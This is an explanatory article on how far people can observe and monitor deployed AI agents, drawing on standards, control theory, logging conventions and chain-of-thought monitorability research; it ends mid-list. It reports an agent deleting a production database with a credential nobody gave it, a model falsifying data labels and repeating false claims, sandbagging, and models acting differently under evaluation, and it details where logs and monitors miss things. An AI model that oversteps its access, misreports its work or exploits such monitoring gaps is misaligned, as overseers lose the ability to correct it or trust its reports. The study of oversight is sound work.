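# Observability of AI systems in operation: how far people can monitor behaviour, and where monitoring fails

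## What it means to observe an AI system in operation

The observability of an AI system is the degree to which a person can work out what the system is doing, and what condition it is in, from what it exposes while it runs. Engineers have long had to judge the internal state of boilers and jet engines from a few dials, and control theory has a formal test of whether such readings are sufficient. A chatbot exposes the text it writes. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser, also exposes the commands it issues, the files it changes and whatever else its makers arranged to record. Overseers, who may be users, operators or specialist reviewers, use this information to watch the system and step in when something goes wrong.

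### Operation, as against training and testing

Developers first train a model, adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data until its outputs are good enough, and then test it. Operation begins when a company or person, called the deployer, puts the system to real use. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), a shared vocabulary from two international standards bodies, lists "operation and monitoring" as a separate stage in a system's life cycle. It also distinguishes test data, which are used to assess a finished model, from production data, which a deployed system takes in during operation. Some systems keep training while they operate, which the standard calls continuous learning, and after a few months such a system may differ from the one that passed the tests.

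Testing an AI system before release can't settle everything about how it will behave in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, explains why. Most tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. The output of AI models typically varies from one run to the next, so one good result doesn't guarantee another on the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when nobody is testing them. This last problem is harder to address, because more testing of the same kind doesn't obviously help.

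Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system once it is at least partly operational. Their six categories range from whether the infrastructure provides a steady service to whether the system promotes human flourishing. A narrower sense is more useful for following what one system does. In this sense, monitoring means observing a running system and comparing its behaviour with what one expects or allows. A company that stores every action its agents take but never compares the record with anything is not monitoring them in this sense. Intervention is any action someone takes in response to monitoring, such as stopping the system, correcting its output or passing the case to a person with more authority.

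### Two conditions for control

Monitoring and intervention depend on each other, and ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 8200, sets out how. A system is controllable if a controller can intervene in its functioning. The controller may be a person or some other external agent, such as a second program. The specification gives two conditions:

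- The system can represent its states to the controller, in a way that lets the controller control it.
- The system can accept the controller's instructions and execute them, so that its state changes.

The first condition is equivalent to observability. The specification defines a "state" as a stage or phase of operation, represented by internal parameters and observable characteristics. The controller has to work from that representation. If a harmless state and a dangerous one look the same from outside, the controller cannot tell whether to stop the system, and even a working stop button is of little use.

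A system can also be observable but not controllable. The ISO/IEC specification defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for instructions or cannot execute them, for instance because a communication link has broken. An overseer might watch such a system in detail but be unable to intervene, which is why ISO/IEC treats controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, though someone still has to do the overseeing.

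How does a controller observe a state? The specification lists three ways:

1. The controller queries the system, calling a function that returns the value of some parameter on demand.
2. The controller receives signals that the system sends about its current state.
3. The controller watches the system's physical behaviour.

A person can query a warehouse robot, receive signals from it, or watch it directly. A coding agent has no body, so the closest equivalent to watching it is to watch what happens to the files, servers and databases it works on. A query helps only someone who thinks to make it. A signal arrives without a request, but someone must have foreseen the need for it and built it in. Watching effects does not require the agent's cooperation, but it shows an effect only after it has happened.

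In software engineering, the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for instrumenting software, describes observability as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. These should include questions that nobody had in mind when they built the program, which the primer calls "unknown unknowns". The program must first emit traces (step-by-step records of single requests or tasks), metrics (measurements over time) and logs (time-stamped entries).

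TS 8200 recommends that designers identify a system's states during design and development, that each state last long enough for people to test it, and that qualified people be able to observe it through means such as logging. Designers can't list every state of a system built with deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, because nobody can determine in advance everything that such a model might output. In the specification's words, "unidentified states can always exist", and a dashboard designed around known states can miss them. The specification also counts uncertain states as unsafe. Read literally, this means that a deep-learning system in a state nobody recognises is unsafe until somebody identifies that state. Enforcing this rule would probably halt many AI agents.

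### Interpretability and explainability

People confuse observability with interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is about understanding what the learned numbers inside a model represent and how they combine to produce an output. Explainability is about giving reasons for an output that a person can follow, such as why a system turned down a particular loan. Observability concerns what the system is doing and what condition it is in. An overseer who sees a system send a deletion command knows something important, even without knowing which internal computation produced the command or being given a reason for it.

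The three are connected. Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties, including its reasoning, among the gaps in current monitoring, and they cite a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation needs access to model internals. Better interpretability tools would give overseers more to monitor. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count explanations as one source of evidence, alongside system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts for odd behaviour. They also warn that explanations and transparency don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

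An explanation can also come too late to prevent harm. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Afterwards the agent produced a confession, which may have been accurate and which supplied the headline of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

### Who watches what

Gaube and colleagues propose defining human oversight as a deliberate activity, aimed at reducing risk, in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Someone who happens to glance at the screen is therefore not overseeing the system. Oversight has to be assigned to someone who is trained for it and whose position in the organisation allows them to act. In the European Union, it is also a legal duty for high-risk systems.

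One person can rarely do all of it, so the framework divides oversight into at least three layers, which the paper illustrates from hospitals.

*Real-time oversight* aims to stop, change or override individual outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist might correct an error in a report that an AI tool has drafted for one patient.

*Systemic oversight* examines many outputs together, which can reveal a problem even when no single output looks wrong. A system designer watches many tasks for drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs, and eventually retrains the model.

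*Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's example, a compliance officer uses patient reports to require that a hospital's model be retrained. The paper describes this layer, too, as real-time monitoring, which seems inconsistent with the example because an officer who works from patient reports usually learns of an error after the patient does.

The layers are roles, and one person may fill several. A radiologist who overrides a wrong finding and then reports a run of similar errors to the developers has acted as a user, a real-time overseer and an informant for the systemic layer. According to the paper, monitoring succeeds when the right information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. Observability in the engineer's sense covers the first condition. The other two depend on the overseer, whose task Gaube and colleagues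 treat as signal detection, which means picking out evidence of trouble from ordinary activity.

This framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and the paper does not measure whether organisations that adopt it suffer less harm. The researchers tried out a documentation template based on it in four domains (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics). In the hiring case, the exercise exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The researchers also concede that real-time oversight, their main focus, may not be feasible for systems of many interacting models. Large numbers of agents working separately can also strain it.

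### Two hundred coding agents

Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents, and each takes one action a minute, such as reading a file, running a test or sending a command to an outside service. Together they take 12,000 actions an hour. Almost all of these are harmless, but one will delete the live database that the company's customers depend on. What would the overseers have to learn to prevent the deletion, and by when?

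The PocketOS case suggests an answer, because Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account. The agent had been on a routine task, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token (a stored credential that works like a password) on the user's machine. It used the token to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, and the command deleted the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and it did so as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

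An overseer in the same position would have needed to know four things. First, the agent was using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Second, that credential carried the broadest of Railway's four kinds of access, covering everything in the customer's account. Third, the next command would delete the production database. The command itself would have been little help in identifying the target, because it referred to the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Fourth, the deletion would take effect at once, and the API allowed no time to undo it. A person who knew Railway from its dashboard could reasonably have believed otherwise, since the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

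Some of these facts could be learned much earlier than others. Anyone could have checked what the token gave access to from the day it was created, long before the agent found it. That check belongs to the systemic layer. The agent's use of the token and the command it was about to send fell to the real-time layer, which had to detect them before the command went out. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the whole deletion took nine seconds. In that time, the 200 agents of the example take 30 actions. Even if all nine seconds had come before the command, which seems unlikely, an overseer would have had only that long to pick the right action out of those 30, look up what the string of letters and digits referred to, and stop the agent.

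Railway was no better placed to notice, because the request carried a valid credential and Railway's API treated it exactly like a request from an automated deployment script. Under TS 8200, a system can operate as specified and still be in an unsafe state, which fairly describes an API that correctly carries out an order to destroy a customer's data. Somebody watching only for malfunctions would have seen none. Rao and colleagues cite the more general difficulty that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring. In the PocketOS case, one company made the model, another made the coding tool and a third hosted the database, while the customer had the most to lose.

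PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours, and Crane reported that the backups had been deleted along with the database. Railway says that the data survived, that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in its interface, and that it has since recovered everything. Railway has an obvious interest in that account, but if it is right, its interface also misled PocketOS for a time about the state of its backups.

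Railway has since changed the API so that deletions there also wait 48 hours and the customer can undo them. This gives people more time to act on what they observe, though it doesn't make an agent easier to observe. Holding every destructive command until a person approves it would also give people time to act, and would do so before any service goes down, provided that the person can tell from the request what the command would destroy. With the 48-hour delay, the overseers of the 200 agents could miss the deletion when it happened and still save the data, even if the agents had by then taken another 576,000 actions. They would probably find out sooner, because car-rental staff tend to telephone when they can't find a customer's booking.

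## Observability as a matter of degree

The condition in TS 8200 that a system can represent its states to a controller seems to be one that a system either meets or fails. Control theory also began with a yes-or-no test. In 1960 the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced observability in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, while working out how to infer the quantities inside a machine that can't be measured from those that can. His examples were a car, an aeroplane and a chemical reactor. The *state* of a machine is the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict its later behaviour. Its *outputs* are the quantities one can measure directly, such as speed or temperature. The machine is observable if someone who follows its outputs for a finite time can work out its state.

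The control theorist Gilbert (1963) pointed out that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain from its available outputs. In the same year, Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable. Kalman also found that two systems whose equations change over time can respond in exactly the same way to a short, sharp push even though one is stable and the other is not, so an engineer who has only those responses can't tell which system is stable.

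Passing the test means much less than one might hope.

### A pass can mean very little

Suppose a machine has two hidden quantities, x₁ and x₂. At each step in time x₁ shrinks to 0.9 of its value and x₂ shrinks to half. A single gauge displays x₁ + e·x₂, where e is a fixed number for how strongly the gauge responds to x₂. An engineer takes two readings, one step apart:

- y₀ = x₁ + e·x₂
- y₁ = 0.9·x₁ + 0.5·e·x₂

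These are two equations in two unknowns, and the engineer can solve them:

- x₁ = (y₁ − 0.5·y₀) / 0.4
- x₂ = (0.9·y₀ − y₁) / (0.4·e)

In the usual notation, the machine has A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and C = [1, e]. Kalman's test requires the matrix with rows C and CA to have full rank, which means that the two equations must be independent. They are independent for every value of e except zero, so the machine passes at e = 0.01 just as it does at e = 1.

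That would settle the matter if the gauge were perfect, but real gauges have errors, and the formula for x₂ divides those errors by 0.4·e. The divisor falls from 0.4 at e = 1 to 0.004 at e = 0.01, where an error of 1 in the second reading throws the estimate of x₂ off by 250. *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* (2013) warns more generally that the rank test may be a poor guide to how close a system is to being unobservable.

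Engineers therefore use a graded measure based on the observability Gramian, a matrix that describes how strongly each combination of the hidden quantities shows up in the readings. The weights from the two equations form a matrix O with rows (1, e) and (0.9, 0.5·e). Multiplying the transpose of O by O gives the Gramian, which has rows (1.81, 1.45·e) and (1.45·e, 1.25·e²). Its smallest eigenvalue, λ, measures how strongly the least visible combination shows up. *Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization* (2009) gives the worst-case error in the state, divided by the size of the noise, as 1/√λ. The table assumes noise of size 1, meaning that the squares of the two reading errors add up to 1.

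| e | Rank test | Smallest eigenvalue | Worst-case error | Sum of the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.053 | 4.3 | 3.06 |
| 0.01 | pass | 0.0000088 | 336 | 1.81 |
| 0 | fail | 0 | no limit | 1.81 |

The worst-case error is almost eighty times as large for one machine as for the other, though both pass the test. A better estimation method would not reduce it, because the error measure is a property of the machine and its gauge. Taking more readings helps only a little. Since x₂ halves at every step, later readings contain less and less of it, and even an unlimited number of readings, with the same total noise, would reduce the error only from 336 to about 119.

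Nearly all of the increase in error is in x₂, where the worst-case error rises from 3.4 to 336, while the error in x₁ is about 2.8 at either value of e. Even at e = 0, where the machine fails the test, the gauge displays x₁ directly, so someone who needs only x₁ is little affected. *The Observability in Unobservable Systems* (2022) defines a measure for one chosen variable, which an engineer can use even when the system as a whole is weakly observable or not observable at all.

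Summarising the Gramian in one number takes some care. The sum of its eigenvalues, called the trace, falls only from 3.06 to 1.81 as the machine becomes practically unobservable, and stays there when x₂ disappears from the gauge. *Neural-inspired Measurement Observability* (2022) gives this failure to reflect lost observability as a reason why the trace isn't usually a first choice. Another popular score, the condition number, divides the largest eigenvalue by the smallest, and its ideal value is 1. Two equally sensitive gauges, one for each hidden quantity, give a condition number of 1. Adding a second gauge for x₁ raises it to 2, which is a worse score, even though the engineer has only gained a reading. *Sensor Placement for Flapping Wing Model Using Stochastic Observability Gramians* (2023) repeats a caution to this effect from Krener and Ide, who introduced the measure. In *Sensor Placement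 on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* (2025), the score adds the condition number to five times the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue, a weight the researchers chose empirically.

No such matrix exists for a language model. The calculation above needed the exact law by which the hidden quantities change and the exact weight of each in the gauge reading. Nobody can write down such a law for the things a coding agent's overseers care about, such as whether it is still working on the assigned task or which database it is about to delete. Any precise figure for an AI agent's observability therefore comes from some method other than a Gramian.

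Some of the reasoning does carry over. Information can be present in a system's output and still be too faint to use. The 200 coding agents take 96,000 actions in an eight-hour day, and one odd line among them is somewhat like the e = 0.01 case, since an overseer who knew exactly what to look for could find it. Observability also depends on both the system and its instruments, so a better log can improve it without any change to the agent. It also differs from one question to the next. A log that shows precisely which files an agent changed may be almost no help in finding out why.

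### How long until someone knows

Kalman's machines change gradually, but an agent's run is a series of separate steps. Engineers call a system that moves in steps a discrete-event system. They model it as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another, only some of which an observer can see. Much of the research is about faults. It normally treats a fault as an unseen event because, as *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) notes, a fault that the observer can see is trivial to diagnose. Diagnosing an unseen fault depends on whether later events reveal it.

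Sampath and colleagues set out the standard approach in 1995. As *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) summarises it, a system is *diagnosable* if an observer can always detect a fault within a finite delay. More exactly, for any run that ends in a fault there is some number k such that, after k further events, every run that would have looked the same to the observer also contains a fault. The observer can then be sure that a fault occurred without knowing which of those runs took place. A weaker property, A-diagnosability, requires only that every faulty run has some possible continuation that would reveal the fault.

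A fault is not diagnosable if a faulty run and a fault-free run can look the same however long both continue. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) reports that the first procedure for checking diagnosability, from Sampath and colleagues, took time exponential in the size of the system, and that others found much faster procedures in 2001 and 2002. All of these procedures need a complete model of the system, and nobody has one for a coding agent.

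It is useful to check whether a harmless action would leave the same record as a harmful one, and people can do this by hand. Suppose a company's log records each command but not the credential the agent used to send it. An agent that sends a command with its own credential and an agent that sends the same command with a token it happened to find will leave identical lines, so an overseer can't distinguish them by reading the log. Adding the credential to each line would fix this.

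The definition puts detection delay inside the measure, since a fault that comes to light too late counts as undetected. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) separate three demands that one might make:

- *Immediate*: the observer knows of an error as soon as it happens.
- *Bounded*: the observer knows within D steps, for some fixed number D.
- *Eventual*: the observer finds out at some point.

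The notes apply them to four small systems. None meets the immediate demand, because the error is invisible when it occurs. Three meet the eventual demand, but one of those three fails the bounded one. After an error, that system can produce its normal output for any number of steps before it switches permanently to a different output. The observer is certain to detect the error eventually but can't say by when, which may be too late to protect a database. Some properties are even harder to monitor, because no finite record can show whether they hold.

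A bound counted in actions still has to be converted into time. Suppose an overseer can always identify the misuse of a credential within 100 further actions, and each agent takes one action a minute. If only the same agent's actions count, identification can take up to an hour and forty minutes. If the actions of any of the 200 agents count, it takes at most thirty seconds. The theory also assumes that another event will always follow. If an agent deletes a database as its last action and then stops, its trace will not get any longer, and the overseers will have to learn of the deletion from the existing trace or from another source.

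### A scale from 0 to 5

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, tried to grade observability for AI systems in a form that people could fill in without any mathematics. They drew on the study of industrial accidents, where one recurring problem is that operators don't grasp what is happening until it is too late. Whether people can intervene in time depends, in their framework, on four indicators:

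- *Time delay* is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours).
- *Observability* runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant inner workings people can understand trivially.
- *Human attention* is how much of the day an operator spends on monitoring when nothing seems wrong. If nobody monitors regularly, it is the time between check-ups.
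- *Correctability* runs from 0, for a failure that is impossible to correct, to 5, for one that is trivial to correct.

Their time delay, T, is the time from an action until its harm is beyond repair. A longer T gives overseers more time to intervene, while detection delay, D, which is easy to confuse with it, uses up some of that time. If someone needs time R to respond, intervention works only if D + R is less than T. Suppose an alert arrives thirty seconds after an agent deletes a volume, and an engineer needs five minutes to cancel the deletion. Under Railway's old API, T was practically zero, so the alert would have been useless. Under the new one, T is 48 hours, so the same alert leaves more than 47 hours to spare.

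Keeping the four indicators separate is the framework's best feature, but its definition of observability mixes them again. Williams and Yampolskiy define observability to include how often and how attentively a person will watch the system, and how easily a detected failure can be corrected. The framework therefore counts attention and correctability twice. Read literally, the definition implies that Railway's 48-hour delay made its customers' agents more observable, which it did not.

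In their worked cases, Williams and Yampolskiy describe the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as "only poorly observable", because most owners can't tell where it has been or where it will go next, yet they give it a 3 for observability. They also mention in that passage that the owner can reset the robot. This may have raised the score, even though correctability is scored separately and the Roomba already gets a 5 for it. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, gets a 1 for observability because the crew can only talk to it and it can lie.

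Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, is a more awkward case. Williams and Yampolskiy rate its observability "0 or 1" because the engineers failed to notice what was happening, though they concede that this is hard to judge without inside information. But anyone could read all of Tay's posts on Twitter, however much or little they could see of its inner workings, and the operators did not read all of them. The engineers' failure to notice is therefore at least as good a reason for a low attention score as for a low observability score.

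The numbers are also ordinal, so they only rank systems. A system that scores 4 is more observable than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as observable, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Williams and Yampolskiy describe only the two ends of the scale, so people could reasonably disagree about everything in between. Averages of such scores mean very little. Their main use of the scores is still sensible, because it needs only a rough ordering. They recommend adding an oversight component or a monitoring protocol when the time delay is very small and either observability or attention is poor, unless the system's effects are trivial.

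*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) provides a more recent set of levels, but they grade supervision rather than observability. Supervision here covers both control and oversight. Control consists of operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures, while oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. The paper adapts its five levels from a Microsoft model. At level 1, teams don't define the risks, and outsiders should regard any controls as "safety-washing". At level 3, teams map their risks and methods of supervision correctly and publicly, but lack a full process for monitoring all the important risks. At level 5, they address all the appropriate risks they have found, publish their measures before any use, even internal, and watch for new risks and changes in the system.

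The levels mostly measure an organisation's planning and paperwork. They also depend partly on what happens in operation, since a lack of continuous monitoring can hold a team at level 4. Still, a level 1 team with no plan might keep a perfect record of everything its agents do.

Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they argue that detection depends on understanding. For example, when a language model changes the code of a complex system, they don't consider watching the changes in real time to be meaningful oversight, because even the system's developers often don't understand what a change will do. This seems right for subtle edits to a large program, but it is too sweeping for cruder actions, since people can recognise the danger of a command that deletes a storage volume without understanding the whole program.

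### Five dimensions and four set-ups

Between them, these works point to at least five respects in which one arrangement for observing a system can be better than another.

- *Coverage* is the share of the relevant behaviour that someone records or reviews.
- *Depth* is how far the record goes beyond results, into actions, reasoning and internal workings.
- *Delay* is the time from an action until an overseer knows of it.
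- *Fidelity* is how accurately the record matches what happened.
- *Comprehensibility* is how readily the people assigned to the job can work out what matters from the record.

The examples so far have mostly taken the instruments' fidelity for granted. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) treats the case in which the same event may produce different readings, or none. This makes diagnosis harder, because a reading that usually goes with a harmless event might have come from a fault. A misleading instrument can be worse than no instrument. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where conflicting information from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion.

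In the example of the company with 200 coding agents, each task takes an agent one hour, or sixty actions. The company could observe its agents in any of four ways. It could have people read each agent's final report when the task ends. It could log every command and have people review the log each evening. It could store the full trace, including the chain of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning), and have people read that each evening. Or it could store the same trace and add an automated monitor that alerts someone at once when an action looks dangerous. The grades below are rough judgments about these imagined set-ups, and another company might grade them differently.

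| Set-up | Coverage | Depth | Delay | Fidelity | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | Results, no steps | Shallow | Up to an hour | Rests on the agent's own account | High: 200 short reports an hour |
| Action log | Every command | Actions without reasons | Up to a working day | High for what it records | Middling: 12,000 terse lines an hour |
| Full trace with chain of thought | Every command, input and result | Actions and stated reasons | Up to a working day | High for actions, uncertain for reasons | Low in bulk, good for a single case |
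| Full trace with live alerts | Everything on record, but people mostly see what the monitor flags | Same as the full trace | Seconds or minutes if flagged, otherwise long | Same as the full trace | Good if the alert is clear |

No set-up in the table matches or beats the others in every column. If an agent deletes a database at 9:30 a.m., someone who reads its final reports may learn of it by 10:30, but only if the agent mentions it. Someone who reads the log in the evening won't know until 6 p.m., but will find the deletion whether or not the agent mentioned it.

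The chain of thought adds depth, but whether it makes the record easier to understand depends on whether the reader is searching for an incident or explaining a known one. The evening's readers have far more text to get through, and the reasons in it may be plausible without being the real ones. An investigator who already knows which deletion to look at, though, will probably find the full trace easier to follow than the bare log, because it shows what the agent had read just before.

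Live alerts cut the delay, but only for actions that the monitor classifies as dangerous. They can also change how much people read of everything else. If the monitor flags one action in a hundred, the overseers receive 120 alerts an hour. If they then read only the flagged actions, nobody looks at the other 11,880 each hour, even though the company still records them all.

A manager might still want a single score and mark each dimension from 0 to 5. The full trace might get 5 for coverage, 4 for depth, 1 for delay, 4 for fidelity and 2 for comprehensibility, which makes 16. Final reports might get 1, 1, 3, 2 and 5, which makes 12. If the company then reads its traces once a month instead of every evening, the mark for delay drops to 0 and the total to 15. That is still well above the total for final reports, even though by then it will be weeks too late to undo any deletion. The total has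 the same defect as the sum of the Gramian's eigenvalues, which hardly changed when one of the hidden quantities became unobservable.

Using the lowest grade instead of the total would be closer to using the smallest eigenvalue. But engineers put the quantities on a common scale before they compute eigenvalues, and the five grades have no common scale, so a 2 for fidelity can't be compared with a 2 for delay. It is safer to keep the grades separate and check them against what the overseers need to find out.

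In the PocketOS case, people needed to find out four things, and the set-ups differ in which of these they would have revealed. Final reports would have revealed none of them before the deletion. An action log would have shown the misused credential, if it recorded credentials, but not which database the volume's identifier referred to. A full trace might have contained an earlier result that tied the identifier to the production database, or reasoning in which the agent stated, perhaps wrongly, what it took the identifier to mean. An alert could have brought either of these to someone's attention, but it could have prevented the deletion only if it came before the command was sent.

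The other two facts, the credential's broad access and the immediate deletion, concern Railway's service and not the agent. Even the most detailed record of the agent's behaviour would not contain them unless the agent had looked them up.

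## What the records of a running system show and hide

An overseer who wasn't watching when an agent acted has to rely on a record of the action. Even someone watching live usually sees a display that software builds from such a record. Several programs handle the information before it reaches the screen, and each can leave something out.

### From an event to a line on a screen

When one of the 200 coding agents calls a tool, the harness, the software around the model, runs it. Instrumentation, code that makes records, records the tool's name and the call's start and end times, and gives the record an identifier. In OpenTelemetry, this kind of timed record is called a span. Each span also carries an identifier for the whole task. The harness sends its spans to storage, where another program joins those with the same task identifier into a trace, and a dashboard displays the trace as a list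 or a timeline.

OpenTelemetry is also developing a shared vocabulary for generative AI, so that records from different products use the same names. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, every release since version 1.37 had changed the AI conventions, which still had "Development" status in May 2026. In June the project moved them to their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that this repository had no official release by 21 August. The field names below come from the last version before the move.

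OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* represents a request to a model as a `chat` span and the use of a tool as an `execute_tool` span. The instrumentation should record the tool's name, and it must record the type of error if the call failed. By default, it leaves out the arguments the agent passed to the tool, the result that came back, the model's instructions, the messages the model received and the text it produced. Someone has to switch these on. OpenTelemetry explains that such content is often large and sensitive, that storage is expensive and that regulations may apply. But with the default settings, a company's log can show that an agent used a tool called `delete_volume` without showing which volume it deleted.

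### A trace in six steps

In the invented trace below, an agent has to free disk space on the staging server, a copy of the live system that developers use for testing. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Step | Time | Recorded by default | Added if the company switches content on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:00 | `invoke_agent`, agent's name, conversation identifier | Instruction: free up space on the staging server |
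| 2 | 14:02:10 | `chat`, model's name, 340 output tokens | A plan to list the storage volumes |
| 3 | 14:03:05 | `execute_tool list_volumes`, no error | Result: vol-7f2, 40 GB; vol-c19, 310 GB |
| 4 | 14:03:20 | `chat`, model's name, 95 output tokens | "vol-c19 looks like an old staging copy" |
| 5 | 14:04:10 | `execute_tool delete_volume`, no error | Argument: vol-c19. Result: "accepted" |
| 6 | 14:04:30 | `chat`, model's name, 60 output tokens | "Removed an unused staging volume, 310 GB freed" |

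The default record shows that the agent requested the deletion of a volume and that no error came back. That is cause for concern, but the record doesn't show whether the volume held disposable data or the production database.

When the trace includes content, the overseer also knows the target, but nothing in the trace links vol-c19 to the staging server. The list in step 3 contains only identifiers and sizes, and the text in step 4 reads like a guess. By step 6, the agent has gone from "looks like an old staging copy" to "an unused staging volume" without checking anything in between. The agent's claim could still be true, but the trace contains no evidence for it. "Accepted" doesn't prove that the data are gone either, since a service like Railway's may now hold a deletion for 48 hours.

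Even the fuller record omits the credential that the agent used, unless the company adds a field for it, because the conventions list none. The names of the model and its provider may also be unreliable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* explain that the instrumentation fills in the provider "based on the instrumentation's best knowledge", because an intermediary may pass requests on to another company. The model that replied can also differ from the one that the harness requested, and the conventions have a separate field for each.

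The overseer also can't conclude that the agent used only two tools. Developers often run tools directly from their own code, and automatic instrumentation may not cover those calls. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument these calls by hand, but if they forget, the tool still runs and the trace looks complete.

### Outputs, tool calls and their effects

People read the final output more readily than the rest of a record, but it is the agent's own account of its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on agents whose reports conceal failures or misrepresent what a tool returned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes a recent case. The testing organisation Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000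 runs and repeated the false claims to a human in answer to some follow-up questions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels far more often, in 36 of 100 runs. Someone who read only Astra's final reports would have had little chance of identifying the 17 runs with falsified labels.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's success verifiable only if someone can check it with evidence other than the model's own account. Tool calls are the most readily available evidence of this kind, if the harness records them and doesn't rely on the model to report them. Calls to an API with a fixed format are the easiest to interpret, because each one names an operation and its arguments, and the service can confirm who is calling, log the request and return a structured reply. An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard leaves clicks and screenshots, from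 which a reader has to reconstruct the operation. A coding agent can write a script and then run it with a short command, and the record of that command may contain little more than the script's file name.

Records of tool calls are enough for some purposes. OpenAI concludes from its tests that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating even to a monitor that couldn't see the model's reasoning. But a correct call can still be unauthorised, and its record won't show whether anybody gave permission.

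To find out what happened to vol-c19, an overseer has to look beyond the agent to the storage service. Comparing the service's list of volumes before and after 14:04 would show whether the volume disappeared. The service's log might show which credential the request carried. It won't show why the request was sent, and if several agents share the credential, it won't show which one sent it. Evidence of effects can also mislead. According to Railway, PocketOS's backups looked lost in the interface when they weren't. Zhu and Cai add that researchers have often evaluated verification and recovery only in settings they can reset afterwards, unlike a live customer database.

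### Why read the chain of thought

None of these layers contains the agent's reasons, and two agents can take identical actions for different reasons. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. If an agent does badly at safety research, its actions alone rarely show whether it did so deliberately. A chain of thought that contains a plan to fail would show that it did.

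*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in a model's written reasoning. On hard enough tasks, current models need to write out intermediate steps because the text serves as their working memory. They also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't strictly need to. The paper calls this opportunity for monitoring fragile, since further training could make the text less informative and new designs could let models reason without it. It argues for studying and preserving the chain of thought but doesn't measure how often monitoring succeeds.

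The need for working memory is the stronger of the two reasons because it doesn't depend on the model's habits, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will show what decided the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures in cases where a model did need its chain of thought to reach the answer. Suppose the storage agent has to write out a long calculation of which volumes to delete. It can still leave out the assumption that decided the outcome, which was that vol-c19 was a staging copy because of its size. The paper's criterion is whether a monitor can identify the key factors behind the answer, since the text can't reflect every detail of the computation.

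A model can also write a fluent chain of thought that has nothing to do with the answer that follows it. OpenAI asked Astra which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it not to reason about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust floating in the air, then answered correctly. It presumably needed no written reasoning to recall a name, so this doesn't show that a model could hide a long plan in the same way.

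### How researchers measure monitorability

The monitorability of a chain of thought is the extent to which a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from that text. It is observability with respect to a chosen question. Guan and colleagues built the main set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and OpenAI still uses it. One model performs a task, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did, and researchers compare the monitor's answer with a label from a grader. There are three kinds of test:

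- *Intervention*: researchers change something in the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- *Process*: the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
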